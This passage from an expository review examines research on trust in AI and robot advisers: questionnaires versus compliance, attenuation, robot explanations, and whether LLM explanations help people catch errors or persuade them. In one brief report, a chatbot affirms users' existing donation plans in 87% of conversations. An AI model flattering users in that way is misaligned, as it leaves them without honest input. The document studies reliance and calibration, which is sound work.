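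Averages can also hide agreement between each person's trust and behaviour. The first wrong recommendation came with the fifth patient. In one of the two series of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 for the fourth patient to 3.6 for the fifth, yet 16 of 34 people accepted the advice. If those 16 had all given a rating of 5 and the other 18 had averaged 2.3, the overall average would be 3.6 and everyone's decision would fit their rating. Alternatively, all 34 might have given ratings close to 3.6 and then split for reasons unrelated to trust. The published averages fit both explanations. The data could distinguish them, but the researchers did not test whether a person's trust rating for a recommendation was related to accepting it.

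Even a strong association between reported trust and behaviour could partly reflect how the questions were asked. The accept-or-reject question came before the trust questions on the same screen, so people who had just accepted a recommendation might have rated it more highly to be consistent. One of the three trust questions also asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation, which nearly repeats the accept-or-reject question.

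### Preferring one adviser to another

Researchers can also give people different advisers and test whether the adviser they rate more highly has more influence. Andreas Kappes and colleagues did this in investment studies published in 2026, with more than 1,250 people. Participants preferred human advice to AI advice, but the two influenced their investments about equally.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human adviser to an automated one, is an old worry. But Musso points out in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that this preference need not affect how much people use the advice they get. In two earlier experiments on this question, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked participants which adviser they preferred and had them play an investment game in which their choices affected their pay. During the game, participants received either human or AI advice. The first experiment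 had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

People can prefer a human adviser without distrusting an AI. Someone may enjoy talking to a financial adviser and still think a computer's forecast is just as good. When only one kind of advice is available, it makes sense to use it if it seems sound, even if one would have preferred the other kind.

Whether AI or human advisers have more influence may also depend on what the adviser does. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly worse. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and promoting the worse one lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to persuade also influenced people's choices,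 but significantly less. The chatbot had as much influence even when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a large difference in reported trust and none in behaviour. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

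People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chatbot's average rating was higher than about four-fifths of the ratings for humans. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), people who talked to a human adviser (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40). In a further analysis, the evidence favoured equal donations in the two advice groups over unequal ones by about five to one.

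People may not have relied on the chatbot and the human advisers equally. When advisers suggested a sum, the chatbot's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. When two advisers recommend similar amounts, it is hard to tell from donations which one people trusted more.

The chatbot also rarely gave people a reason to change their minds. It affirmed what they were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If Karin plans to donate £30 and the chatbot calls that a generous and sensible choice, she will give £30 whether she trusts it completely or ignores it. The study shows that a more trusted adviser need not change people's decisions, but it can't show that trust had no effect on compliance. A better test would have the advisers recommend a sum well away from each person's initial plan and measure how far people moved towards it.

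A difference between two groups is also weak evidence about individuals. Even if the two advisers had equal influence on average, the people who trusted the chatbot most might still have followed it most. Conversely, trust and behaviour may not agree among individuals even when neither differs between groups. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports no preference for a human financial adviser over an automated one called FinBot, in either trust or investment, but this doesn't show whether people who trusted their adviser more also invested more. The money was also hypothetical.

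### Why agreement varies

One reason reported trust and behaviour don't agree more closely is the mismatch Ajzen and Fishbein identified between general questions and specific behaviour. The face-matching participants answered questions about AI in general, while their adherence score measured how they used one system. Even the Jian checklist was too broad for the aviators. It gave one score per trial, which couldn't account for both decisions when an aviator handed over resource management but kept control of communications.

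Preferences for an adviser vary in the same way. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference for AI or human advice on ten topics, from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 63, which suggests a general preference for humans. People leaned most strongly towards humans for dating and relationships, and leaned towards AI only for technology and software, where the average was 46. Someone's average across the topics could therefore be a poor guide to whether they would take a chatbot's advice on buying a laptop.

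Timing also affects agreement, because people's ratings change with what they have seen a system do and how well things turned out for them. None of the robot, aviator, face-matching and clinician analyses tested whether people's ratings of the system predicted their later use of it. The clinician analysis came closest. Across consecutive patients, trust in one recommendation predicted trust in the next, but the analysis did not test whether it also predicted acceptance of the next recommendation.

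Correlations are also low when there is little variation between people. Among participants who had a perfect reconnaissance robot, average compliance was above 90% and average trust was above 6 out of 7. If everyone follows 23 or 24 recommendations out of 24, a questionnaire can at best predict who will make one exception, and that exception may be accidental. Testing the same questionnaire with a mixture of good and bad robots will produce a higher correlation because there are larger differences to predict, even though the questionnaire is no better.

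Behaviour also has causes other than trust, such as workload in the case of the aviators. In face matching, people could see the photographs and often overruled the system. Mueller and colleagues suspected that people's judgements of likeness differed from the system's, so they asked another 111 people to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. For pairs that did show the same man, these ratings correlated at 0.54 with the system's similarity scores, so some pairs that the system correctly matched must have looked quite different to people. Someone who trusts a system may still disbelieve it when what they see seems clearly to contradict it.

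People also differ in how they respond when a machine's estimate differs from their own. Love and colleagues had 89 people estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a display, see a machine's estimate, and then revise their own. The most common response was to move a roughly constant fraction of the way towards the machine's figure. But some people gave proportionally more weight to advice that was far from their own estimate, as if it made them doubt themselves, while others gave it less, as if it made them doubt the machine. Two people with the same overall trust in a machine might therefore respond in opposite ways when its estimate is far from theirs.

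### How measurement error hides a relationship

Even if trust and behaviour are closely related, random error in either measure will make them look less so. A participant may misread a statement, or click the wrong button at one building. The reliability of a measure is the proportion of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people instead of such errors. Random errors spread the scores out without making the two measures rise and fall together any more than they did before. A correlation divides how much two measures vary together by how much each varies, so the extra spread reduces it. This is called attenuation, and the formula is:

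observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and compliance is 0.6. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, but the behavioural measure, which uses only a few decisions, has a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The researchers will therefore find that trust and compliance share 13% of their variance, when the true figure is 36%.

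Recording more decisions helps. If every decision is an equally good indicator of a person's general tendency to comply, and one decision has reliability *r*, the average of *k* decisions has this reliability:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.1, six decisions give a reliability of 0.4, as in the example, and 24 decisions give 0.73. The observed correlation would then rise from 0.36 to about 0.49, even with the same people and questionnaire. This is one reason to be careful with studies that compare a long questionnaire with a single choice.

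Researchers can rearrange the attenuation formula to estimate the true correlation, dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction barely changes the face-matching result. Its questionnaire had an alpha of 0.84, and even if the reliability of adherence had been as low as 0.4, the correlation would move only from −0.04 to −0.07. Spillner and colleagues' correlation of 0.25 would rise to 0.42 with the reliabilities in the example, but that estimate depends on the assumed reliabilities being accurate.

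The correction for attenuation also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a participant has just died in the simulation, frustration might lower her trust rating and make her ignore the next few recommendations. This shared error would raise the observed correlation, and the correction would inflate it further.

A corrected correlation helps a psychologist who wants to know how closely trust and compliance are related. A designer who has to forecast what users will do from the answers they actually gave needs the uncorrected correlation, which is 0.36 in the example. To make better forecasts, she would have to improve the questionnaire or forecast behaviour over more decisions.

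## What explanations changed in the robot experiments

Designers who can't predict which people will ignore a robot's advice can still change what the robot tells everyone. Wang and colleagues designed the reconnaissance experiments to study the effects of such changes. Years later, Gurney and colleagues reused the data to compare predictors of compliance. Explanations had no clear overall effect on compliance in one experiment, lowered it in another and raised it in a third. In all three, though, the more informative explanations helped people make more correct decisions when the robot was fallible.

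### Turning a calculation into a sentence

In the studies of trust that Wang and colleagues built on, researchers had written the explanations by hand. That is impractical when the reasons for a recommendation change from one building to the next, so Wang and colleagues had the robot's software generate explanations from the POMDP, the planning model that chose its recommendations. According to *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015), the model contains the hidden facts that matter, such as whether gunmen are inside a building, and the probability that each sensor will detect them. It also contains a reward, a number that rises when the team searches every building and the participant stays healthy, and falls as time passes.

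An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose one building in five contains gunmen. According to the robot's model, its camera misses gunmen 5% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Its microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of buildings without them. In all other cases, it picks up friendly talk. At the next building, the camera detects nobody, but the microphone picks up suspicious talk.

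Out of 1,000 buildings, 200 would contain gunmen and 800 would not. The camera would detect nobody in 10 of the 200 and in all of the 800. The microphone would pick up suspicious talk in 8 of those 10 and in 80 of those 800. So 88 buildings would produce both readings, and 8 of them (9%) would contain gunmen. If the talk had been friendly, the chance of danger would have been 2 in 722, or 0.3%.

The robot then compares its two possible recommendations. If a death carries a ten-minute penalty, the gear is worth wearing only when the risk is above 10%, so at 9% the robot calls the building safe. If the researchers give the participant's health less weight in the reward, the robot will call riskier buildings safe to finish sooner.

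A template is a sentence with a gap for a value from the model. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, give a template for each of six parts of the model:

| Part of the model | What the robot can tell the participant |
|---|---|
| Chosen action | The doctor's office is safe |
| Probability of the hidden facts | It is 67% confident in this assessment |
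| Probable outcomes | Entering without gear carries a 33% chance of injury |
| Sensor readings | Its sensors have detected traces of chemicals |
| Sensor reliability | Its camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Rewards | The gear will slow the participant down a little |

To state its confidence, the robot looks up the probability that the building is safe, 91% in the example, and puts it in the gap. The explanation accurately reports the robot's calculation, but the calculation can be wrong.

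### Which explanations exposed the faulty camera

Suppose the camera in the example is broken and never detects gunmen, but the robot's model still uses a 5% miss rate. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 160 of the 200 buildings with gunmen and in 80 of the other 800. When the camera detects nobody and the talk is suspicious, the real chance of danger is therefore 160 in 240, or 67%. The robot still calculates 9% and calls the building safe.

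Lena's robot reports all three sensor readings. She dies in a building where the camera detected nobody but the microphone picked up suspicious talk, and she begins to doubt the camera. From then on she wears the gear whenever the talk is suspicious. When the talk is friendly and the other sensors detect nothing, she leaves the gear off, because the chance of danger is about 5% (40 in 760). She now makes better decisions than the robot from the same readings, because she knows more about the camera.

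Milan's robot reports only its confidence. He can't know that the camera is broken, but he can notice that the robot was 91% confident when it was wrong and 99.7% confident at most of the buildings where it was right. So he puts on the gear whenever the figure is lower than usual. The 91% is far too high, since such a building is safe only 33% of the time, but the figure still helps him because it is lower when the robot is more likely to be wrong.

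The first explanations that Wang and colleagues tested left out the microphone, one of the robot's three sensors, and mentioned only the other two. When the camera was broken, the robot gave the same message for a building full of gunmen as for an empty one. In the example, someone who knew about the fault would still face a 20% chance of danger after each such message, and should wear the gear every time. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem after their first round of data and added the two kinds of explanation that Lena and Milan received, one with the microphone's reading and one with the robot's confidence.

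### Results with the faulty robot

Two papers from 2016 report the results, one covering 140 people and the other 202. They are not independent studies. The average scores of the groups that appear in both papers are virtually identical, and the larger paper adds the people who received the two-sensor explanations. These are its results for the faulty robot:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
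|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

A correct decision means wearing the gear in a dangerous building and leaving it off in a safe one. The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved ability ratings, correct decisions and mission success, and their effects did not differ significantly. In the first round of data, the two-sensor explanation made people feel they understood the robot's decisions better, but it had no other detectable effect.

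Explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures when the robot was never wrong. Across both robots, Wang and colleagues found that ability ratings averaged 6.2 with confidence statements, 6.3 with three-sensor explanations and 5.4 without explanations. Compliance was 86% with either kind of explanation and 84% without, which was not a significant difference.

That small overall difference combines changes in opposite directions. With confidence statements, compliance was about ten points higher when the robot was faulty and about six points lower when it was perfect. Neither difference was significant on its own, but the effect of explanations on compliance differed significantly between the two robots. With 20 to 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

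### Separating right advice from wrong advice

Even the ten-point rise understates how much people's use of the faulty robot changed. The published averages make it possible to estimate how often people followed its right and wrong recommendations. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that were wrong, *R* the share of right recommendations that people followed, and *W* the share of wrong ones that they followed. A decision is correct if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so:

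compliance = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*

correct decisions = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × (1 − *W*)

Adding the two equations eliminates *W*, and subtracting one from the other eliminates *R*. Rearranging the results gives:

*R* = (compliance + correct decisions − *e*) ÷ (2 × (1 − *e*))

*W* = 0.5 + (compliance − correct decisions) ÷ (2 × *e*)

Wang and colleagues give an error rate of 16.7%, or four buildings in 24. For people who received no explanation:

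*R* = (0.742 + 0.719 − 0.167) ÷ 1.666 = 0.78

*W* = 0.5 + (0.742 − 0.719) ÷ 0.334 = 0.57

The same calculation for each group gives these estimates, which do not appear in either paper:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

People who saw the robot's confidence followed about 3.7 more of its 20 right recommendations and 1.2 fewer of its four wrong ones than people who got no explanation. Together, these changes led to nearly five more correct decisions. But compliance rose by only 2.5 buildings out of 24, because the increase in following right advice was partly offset by the decrease in following wrong advice. If the robot had been wrong half the time, the same changes in *R* and *W* would have lowered compliance by about five percentage points,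 and a researcher who looked only at compliance might have concluded that the explanations had damaged trust.

The estimates depend on the error rate, which Gurney and colleagues give as 20% for the same robot. Using that figure leaves the pattern unchanged. People without explanations followed an estimated 79% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, while people who saw the robot's confidence followed 98% and 32%. Compliance and correct decisions should be equal when a robot is never wrong. The data pass this check, since the two match to the decimal in the groups with the perfect robot.

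People without explanations were right 72% of the time, but would have been right 83% of the time if they had always followed the faulty robot. People who saw the robot's confidence were right 92% of the time. They could not have done this just by complying more, so they must have rejected some of its wrong advice.

### Differences between the groups

The 2016 comparison is not a clean randomised experiment, because Wang and colleagues recruited the no-explanation and two-sensor groups in a first round and the three-sensor and confidence groups in a second. The most important comparison is therefore between people who took part at different times. For the second round, the researchers also cut a sentence from the messages that advised people to wear the gear, because it repeated the robot's verdict.

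People also dropped out unevenly, with incomplete records only in the groups that received explanations. The smaller paper, which leaves out the two-sensor groups, excluded 20 of its 160 participants, and all 20 must have come from the roughly 100 people in the three-sensor and confidence groups. If less careful people were more likely to leave, the explanations would have looked more helpful than they were.

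Dropouts alone are unlikely to explain the result. Suppose a fifth of the people who saw the faulty robot's confidence had left, and that they would have been right only half the time if they had stayed. The group's average would then have been 0.8 × 91.9 + 0.2 × 50 = 83.5%, still well above 71.9%. There is also no sign that the second round attracted better participants. With the perfect robot, second-round participants made correct decisions 93.0% of the time with sensor explanations and 87.8% with confidence statements, compared with 93.4% for first-round participants who got no explanation.

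The figures for mission success are harder to interpret. People with the perfect robot succeeded in 77% of their missions without explanations and 95% with confidence statements, even though the group without explanations made more correct decisions. The difference in mission success was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. It could also reflect the kind of mistakes people made, since unnecessary gear wastes a minute but missing gear can be fatal. Something else may also have changed between the two rounds.

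### Why people rated a faulty robot so highly

People given either of the more helpful explanations rated the faulty robot's ability at about 6.1 out of 7. Ratings for the perfect robot were between 6.2 and 6.6. The camera was still faulty, but a designer who saw only these ratings could easily miss that.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the higher trust ratings may look like a problem, because they wanted people to know when to trust the robot, not to trust it more. They suggest that the ratings rose because the explanations made the robot more useful. The two-sensor results support this. That explanation was just as wordy but didn't help anyone decide what to do, and the robot's rating stayed at 4.3. Wang and colleagues contrast their explanations with those in the 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people learned beforehand why an automated aid might make mistakes.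 Those explanations worked more like an excuse, increasing trust in the aid without helping anyone spot a particular error.

A later analysis of the 105 people who had the faulty robot also suggests that the ratings partly reflected its usefulness. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, compared the ability rating that people gave after each mission with what they had just done:

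| Correlation of the rating with | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correct decisions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

In every mission, reported trust was more closely related to correct decisions than to compliance. People who rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed a correct one gave higher trust ratings than people who followed both. Measured by compliance, the people who rejected the wrong recommendation would have appeared less trusting.

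The same analysis found that people who followed the robot's first recommendation in the second mission had given it significantly higher ratings after the first mission. The same pattern held between the second and third missions. So a questionnaire about this particular robot helped predict people's next choice, unlike the Disposition to Trust Inventory.

However, the analysis combined all four explanation groups, so differences between the groups may account for part of these correlations, as they do for the 0.43 correlation between trust and compliance.

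### Confidence statements at West Point

Every cadet in the cadet experiment worked with robots that explained themselves and robots that did not, so the comparison does not rely on different people in different groups. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues reported the results in *Is It My Looks?* (2018). They analysed data from 61 cadets, and Gurney and colleagues later reused the data from 53. The robots that explained themselves stated their confidence, and every robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings in its mission.

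| | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correct diagnosis of the fault | 41% | 28% |

All five differences were statistically significant. Reported trust rose by two points while compliance fell by ten, so researchers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the confidence statements increased trust, depending on which measure they used.

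The equations from the 2016 experiment help to explain this. If a correct decision means the same thing here, cadets without explanations followed about 86% of the robot's right recommendations and practically all of its wrong ones, so almost every time they overruled the robot, it had been right. (The formula gives an impossible 101% for the wrong ones, but rounding in the published 69% could account for the excess.) With confidence statements, they followed about 90% of the right recommendations and 35% of the wrong ones.

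Confidence statements lowered compliance because cadets followed fewer wrong recommendations. In a typical mission without explanations, a cadet followed all three wrong recommendations and rejected one or two of the 12 right ones. With confidence statements, a cadet still rejected about one right recommendation but followed only one of the wrong ones.

The rules of the mission may explain why compliance started so high. The team had ten minutes to search the town, and an injury lost them three. The gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off, so wearing it in all 15 buildings would have used up all their time. Participants in 2016 could be cautious everywhere and still finish, but cadets had to take some risks, and a confidence figure helped them choose which ones.

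Cadets who saw confidence statements felt that they understood the robot better, but they were worse at saying which of its parts needed repair. The confidence figure gives no information about the parts, so it could not have helped directly with that question. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets who saw no figure had to work out for themselves what was wrong. This may not matter much for someone who only has to decide whether to wear the gear, but it matters more if the same person has to report the fault to an engineer. It is also a reason not to treat people's claims to understand a system as evidence that they do.

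Some of the robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant effect on trust, compliance or correct decisions. In the first mission, dog-shaped robots got lower trust ratings than conventional ones (3.6 compared with 4.4), but the difference disappeared from the second mission onwards. The effect of confidence statements on trust lasted throughout.

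### A robot that explained what it had learned

Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, needed a different way to generate explanations for the 45-building mission. Their robot used a kind of reinforcement learning that does not calculate the probability that gunmen are present, so they could not put that figure in a template.

The software expressed the robot's current decision rule as a decision tree, a series of questions about the sensor readings that ends in a recommendation. It used the path through the tree to explain each decision. For instance, the robot might call a building dangerous because its sensor had detected chemicals. After each update, the software used changes in the tree to explain what the robot had learned. In one such message, the robot said that it had been wrong and had updated its model, but that the same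 readings would still lead to the same recommendation. This warned the participant that the mistake could happen again.

One group received no explanation, another received explanations of the robot's decisions, and a third received explanations of both its decisions and its learning. In Gurney and colleagues' summary, the third group complied significantly more than either of the others and made significantly more correct choices. Gurney and colleagues report no such gain from explaining the decisions alone. The third group's extra compliance seemed to come mostly from following the advice to leave the gear off.

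This is somewhat surprising, since explaining a decision by its sensor readings resembles the three-sensor explanation that worked in 2016. One possible reason is that a path through a decision tree includes only the readings the tree checked to reach that recommendation. In the earlier experiment, a conflicting reading from another sensor exposed the broken camera, but participants would not hear about such a reading if it was not on the path.

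The type of explanation had a modest effect on compliance, accounting for 4% of the variation in the data from 148 people that Gurney and colleagues later analysed. If the three groups were equal in size and the first two complied equally often, the third group's compliance differed from theirs by about eight percentage points, or three to four buildings out of 44. In this slightly smaller sample, the overall difference between the three groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

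The improvement in correct choices is also harder to interpret than in the other experiments. The learning robot was right at 40 of the 45 buildings, but participants made only 29.4 correct choices on average. They therefore rejected at least ten of its 40 right recommendations on average, and almost any increase in compliance would have helped them. Following a random 70% of the advice would have produced an average of 29.5 correct choices (28 from following right advice and 1.5 from rejecting wrong advice), and following a random 78% would have produced 32.3. The learning explanations may have helped people to tell good advice from bad, or just reassured them.

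In the cadet experiment, admitting mistakes and promising to improve did not affect compliance, which is some evidence against reassurance. But the cadets had a new robot in every mission, so they never saw whether a robot improved as promised, whereas participants with the learning robot kept the same one for all 45 buildings.

### In what sense explanations shaped compliance

Wang and colleagues note that when the robots stated their confidence, cadets followed 78.9% of the recommendations, close to the 80% that were right. They treat this match, together with the better decisions, as a sign of calibrated trust. The match alone would be weak evidence, because cadets who followed 78.9% of the recommendations at random would have been right 67% of the time. The cadets were right 85% of the time because they chose which recommendations to follow better than chance.

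Whether such an improvement raises or lowers compliance depends largely on which advice people were already following. The cadets had been following almost all of the wrong advice, so they could reject much more of it but accept little more of the right advice. In 2016, people had been rejecting more than a fifth of the faulty robot's right advice, and most of the change came from accepting more of it. When a robot explained itself, information about a particular recommendation affected whether people followed it, but this does not mean that explanations made people more compliant in general. For the learning robot, compliance and correct choices both increased, but the results don't show that people became more selective.

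The feedback at each building probably mattered too. Without it, Milan could not have learned that 91% was a bad sign, and he would probably have taken that figure as a good reason to leave his gear off.

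## When explanations help people catch AI errors and when they persuade

The reconnaissance robots could only report what was in their own models, so a broken camera showed up in the sensor readings and the confidence figure. A language model, by contrast, can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Whether such an explanation helps depends on how people use it.

Some people treat an explanation as evidence and compare the reasons with what they know or can see. Others don't read it, but take the fact that the system gives reasons as a sign of competence. An explanation can also save effort, if checking an answer with its help is quicker than solving the problem from scratch. People who would have accepted the answer unchecked may then look at it properly. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

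| How the explanation works | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence that people check | They follow more of it | They follow less of it |
| As a sign of competence | They follow more of it | They follow more of it |
| By saving effort | Little change | They follow less of it, if checking becomes worth the trouble |

Good evidence doesn't always save effort. A ten-page proof may be excellent evidence that nobody has time to read.

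Overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helped people catch errors or persuaded them to accept more advice. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and adding an explanation that nobody reads makes people accept ten percentage points more of the AI's advice, right and wrong alike. They gain seven correct decisions and lose three, so their accuracy rises by four percentage points even though nobody has checked the advice.

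### When checking is worth the effort

By the early 2020s, most experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason, drawing on the idea from behavioural economics that people weigh mental effort against its benefits. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, work the problem out alone, or use the explanation to check it, and tends to choose whichever seems most worth the effort. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation had often taken about as much work as doing the task. Reading an argument about a passage of text, for example, can take as much effort as reading the passage.

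The researchers tested this by asking participants which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In one of these experiments, participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, or one cent every three seconds, and in half of the mazes they earned another 50 cents for a correct answer. Suppose Nadia values her time at the basic rate. She needs 60 seconds to solve a hard maze, 10 seconds to trace a highlighted path, and 50 seconds to follow the same path written out as directions such as "left, up, right". One time in five she finds a mistake and has to solve the maze herself, which adds 12 seconds on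 average.

expected gain in cents = 50 × chance of a correct answer − seconds spent ÷ 3

| What Nadia does | Average time | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's suggestion | 0 seconds | 40 cents |
| Solves the hard maze herself | 60 seconds | 30 cents |
| Checks the written path | 62 seconds | 29 cents |
| Checks the highlighted path | 22 seconds | 43 cents |

Nadia does best to accept the AI's suggestion, errors included, when it comes with a written path or no explanation, and to check it when the path is highlighted. If the maze were easy enough to solve in five seconds, she would gain 48 cents by solving it herself and wouldn't need an explanation. If the AI were right 95% of the time, she would gain 47.5 cents by accepting its suggestion and about 46 cents by checking the highlighted path, so she would stop checking and miss all of its errors.

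The five experiments, with 731 participants in total, mostly came out as the account predicts:

- Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but not in the smallest. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes and didn't find a clear one.
- People who saw written paths accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw highlighted ones, and about as many as people who got no explanation.
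- When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, people accepted none of the wrong suggestions.
- Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.
- When people could choose between a maze with an explanation and a better-paid one without, they gave up more pay for the explanation if the maze was harder or the path was highlighted.

The published effects are model coefficients rather than percentages. For highlighted paths in the largest mazes, the coefficient was 1.74 (95% range 0.89 to 2.76). If the coefficients are log-odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 5.7 times as high without the path (95% range 2.4 to 16). At that best estimate, someone who would accept 60% of wrong suggestions without the path would accept about 21% with it. The effect is large but imprecisely measured. The perfect result with blue paths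 came from only 15 people, who each saw three wrong suggestions.

Written paths did not increase overreliance, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes a system look competent. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately left out features known to raise trust. For example, they called the AI's answers "suggestions" and emphasised that people could reject them. People solving these mazes were therefore less likely to be persuaded than people using a confident chatbot.

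A maze also allows an unusually good kind of explanation, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. When an explanation lists the symptoms behind a diagnosis, the patient can have every one of them and the diagnosis can still be wrong.

The account is also hard to disprove, because any feeling can count as a cost or benefit. In the first three experiments, participants received no bonus for correct answers, so they had no financial reason to check. Many did anyway, perhaps because they enjoyed the mazes or wanted to do well. The account is most useful for predicting whether people will check more or less when the effort or reward changes. It is less useful for predicting how many will check.

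### Fluent reasons and stated probabilities

In later experiments with language models, explanations have sometimes persuaded people and sometimes helped them catch errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on a model's answers, including wrong ones. But inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce overreliance, and clickable sources increased reliance on right answers while reducing it on wrong ones. Both gave people a way to spot the model's errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which people who saw a model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

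Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations on two kinds of problem and got very different results. They began with visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer at each step. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the image had most affected another model's answer. The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

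In the second experiment, 100 students, split into five groups of 20, each solved ten hard puzzles. One group worked alone, and the others had an AI that was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Cohen and colleagues counted how often people recovered from an error by rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one. People who read Claude's explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2%), while people who saw a probability for each possible answer recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%).

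These results don't establish that fluent explanations hide errors or that probabilities expose them. The revised paper reports that the differences in recovery across the four groups with AI support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and comparing only the highest and lowest of four small groups exaggerates the contrast. The explanation and probability groups also had different AI models, which may have failed on different puzzles even though their overall accuracy was similar, at about 57% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

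The definition of recovery also makes a low recovery rate on very hard puzzles weak evidence of persuasion. Someone who rejected the explanation but then picked a different wrong panel counted as failing to recover, just like someone who believed it. Students without any AI solved only 24.6% of these puzzles, so many people who distrusted a wrong answer would not have found the right one.

The third experiment used logic questions from the law-school admission test, with 80 students and answers from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right six times out of ten.

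| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people follow more right answers and correct more wrong ones. Explanations that only made the AI look competent would have had just the first effect, so at least some people must have used the reasons as evidence. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%, but it left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The accuracy result is firmer than the error-correction result, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, and one may be a copying mistake.

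Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because readers can compare it directly with the passage, whereas they have to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. That fits the idea that people check when checking is easy. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had used a similar task as an example where reading the explanation takes as much effort as answering the question. Perhaps ChatGPT-5's arguments were easier to follow than the experts' explanations from Bansal's earlier experiment with law-school questions. The visual and verbal experiments also used different AI models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task.

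The probabilities worked less well on the law-school questions because the language model often gave a very high probability to its answer even when it was wrong. The faulty reconnaissance robot's confidence had tended to be lower when it was mistaken.

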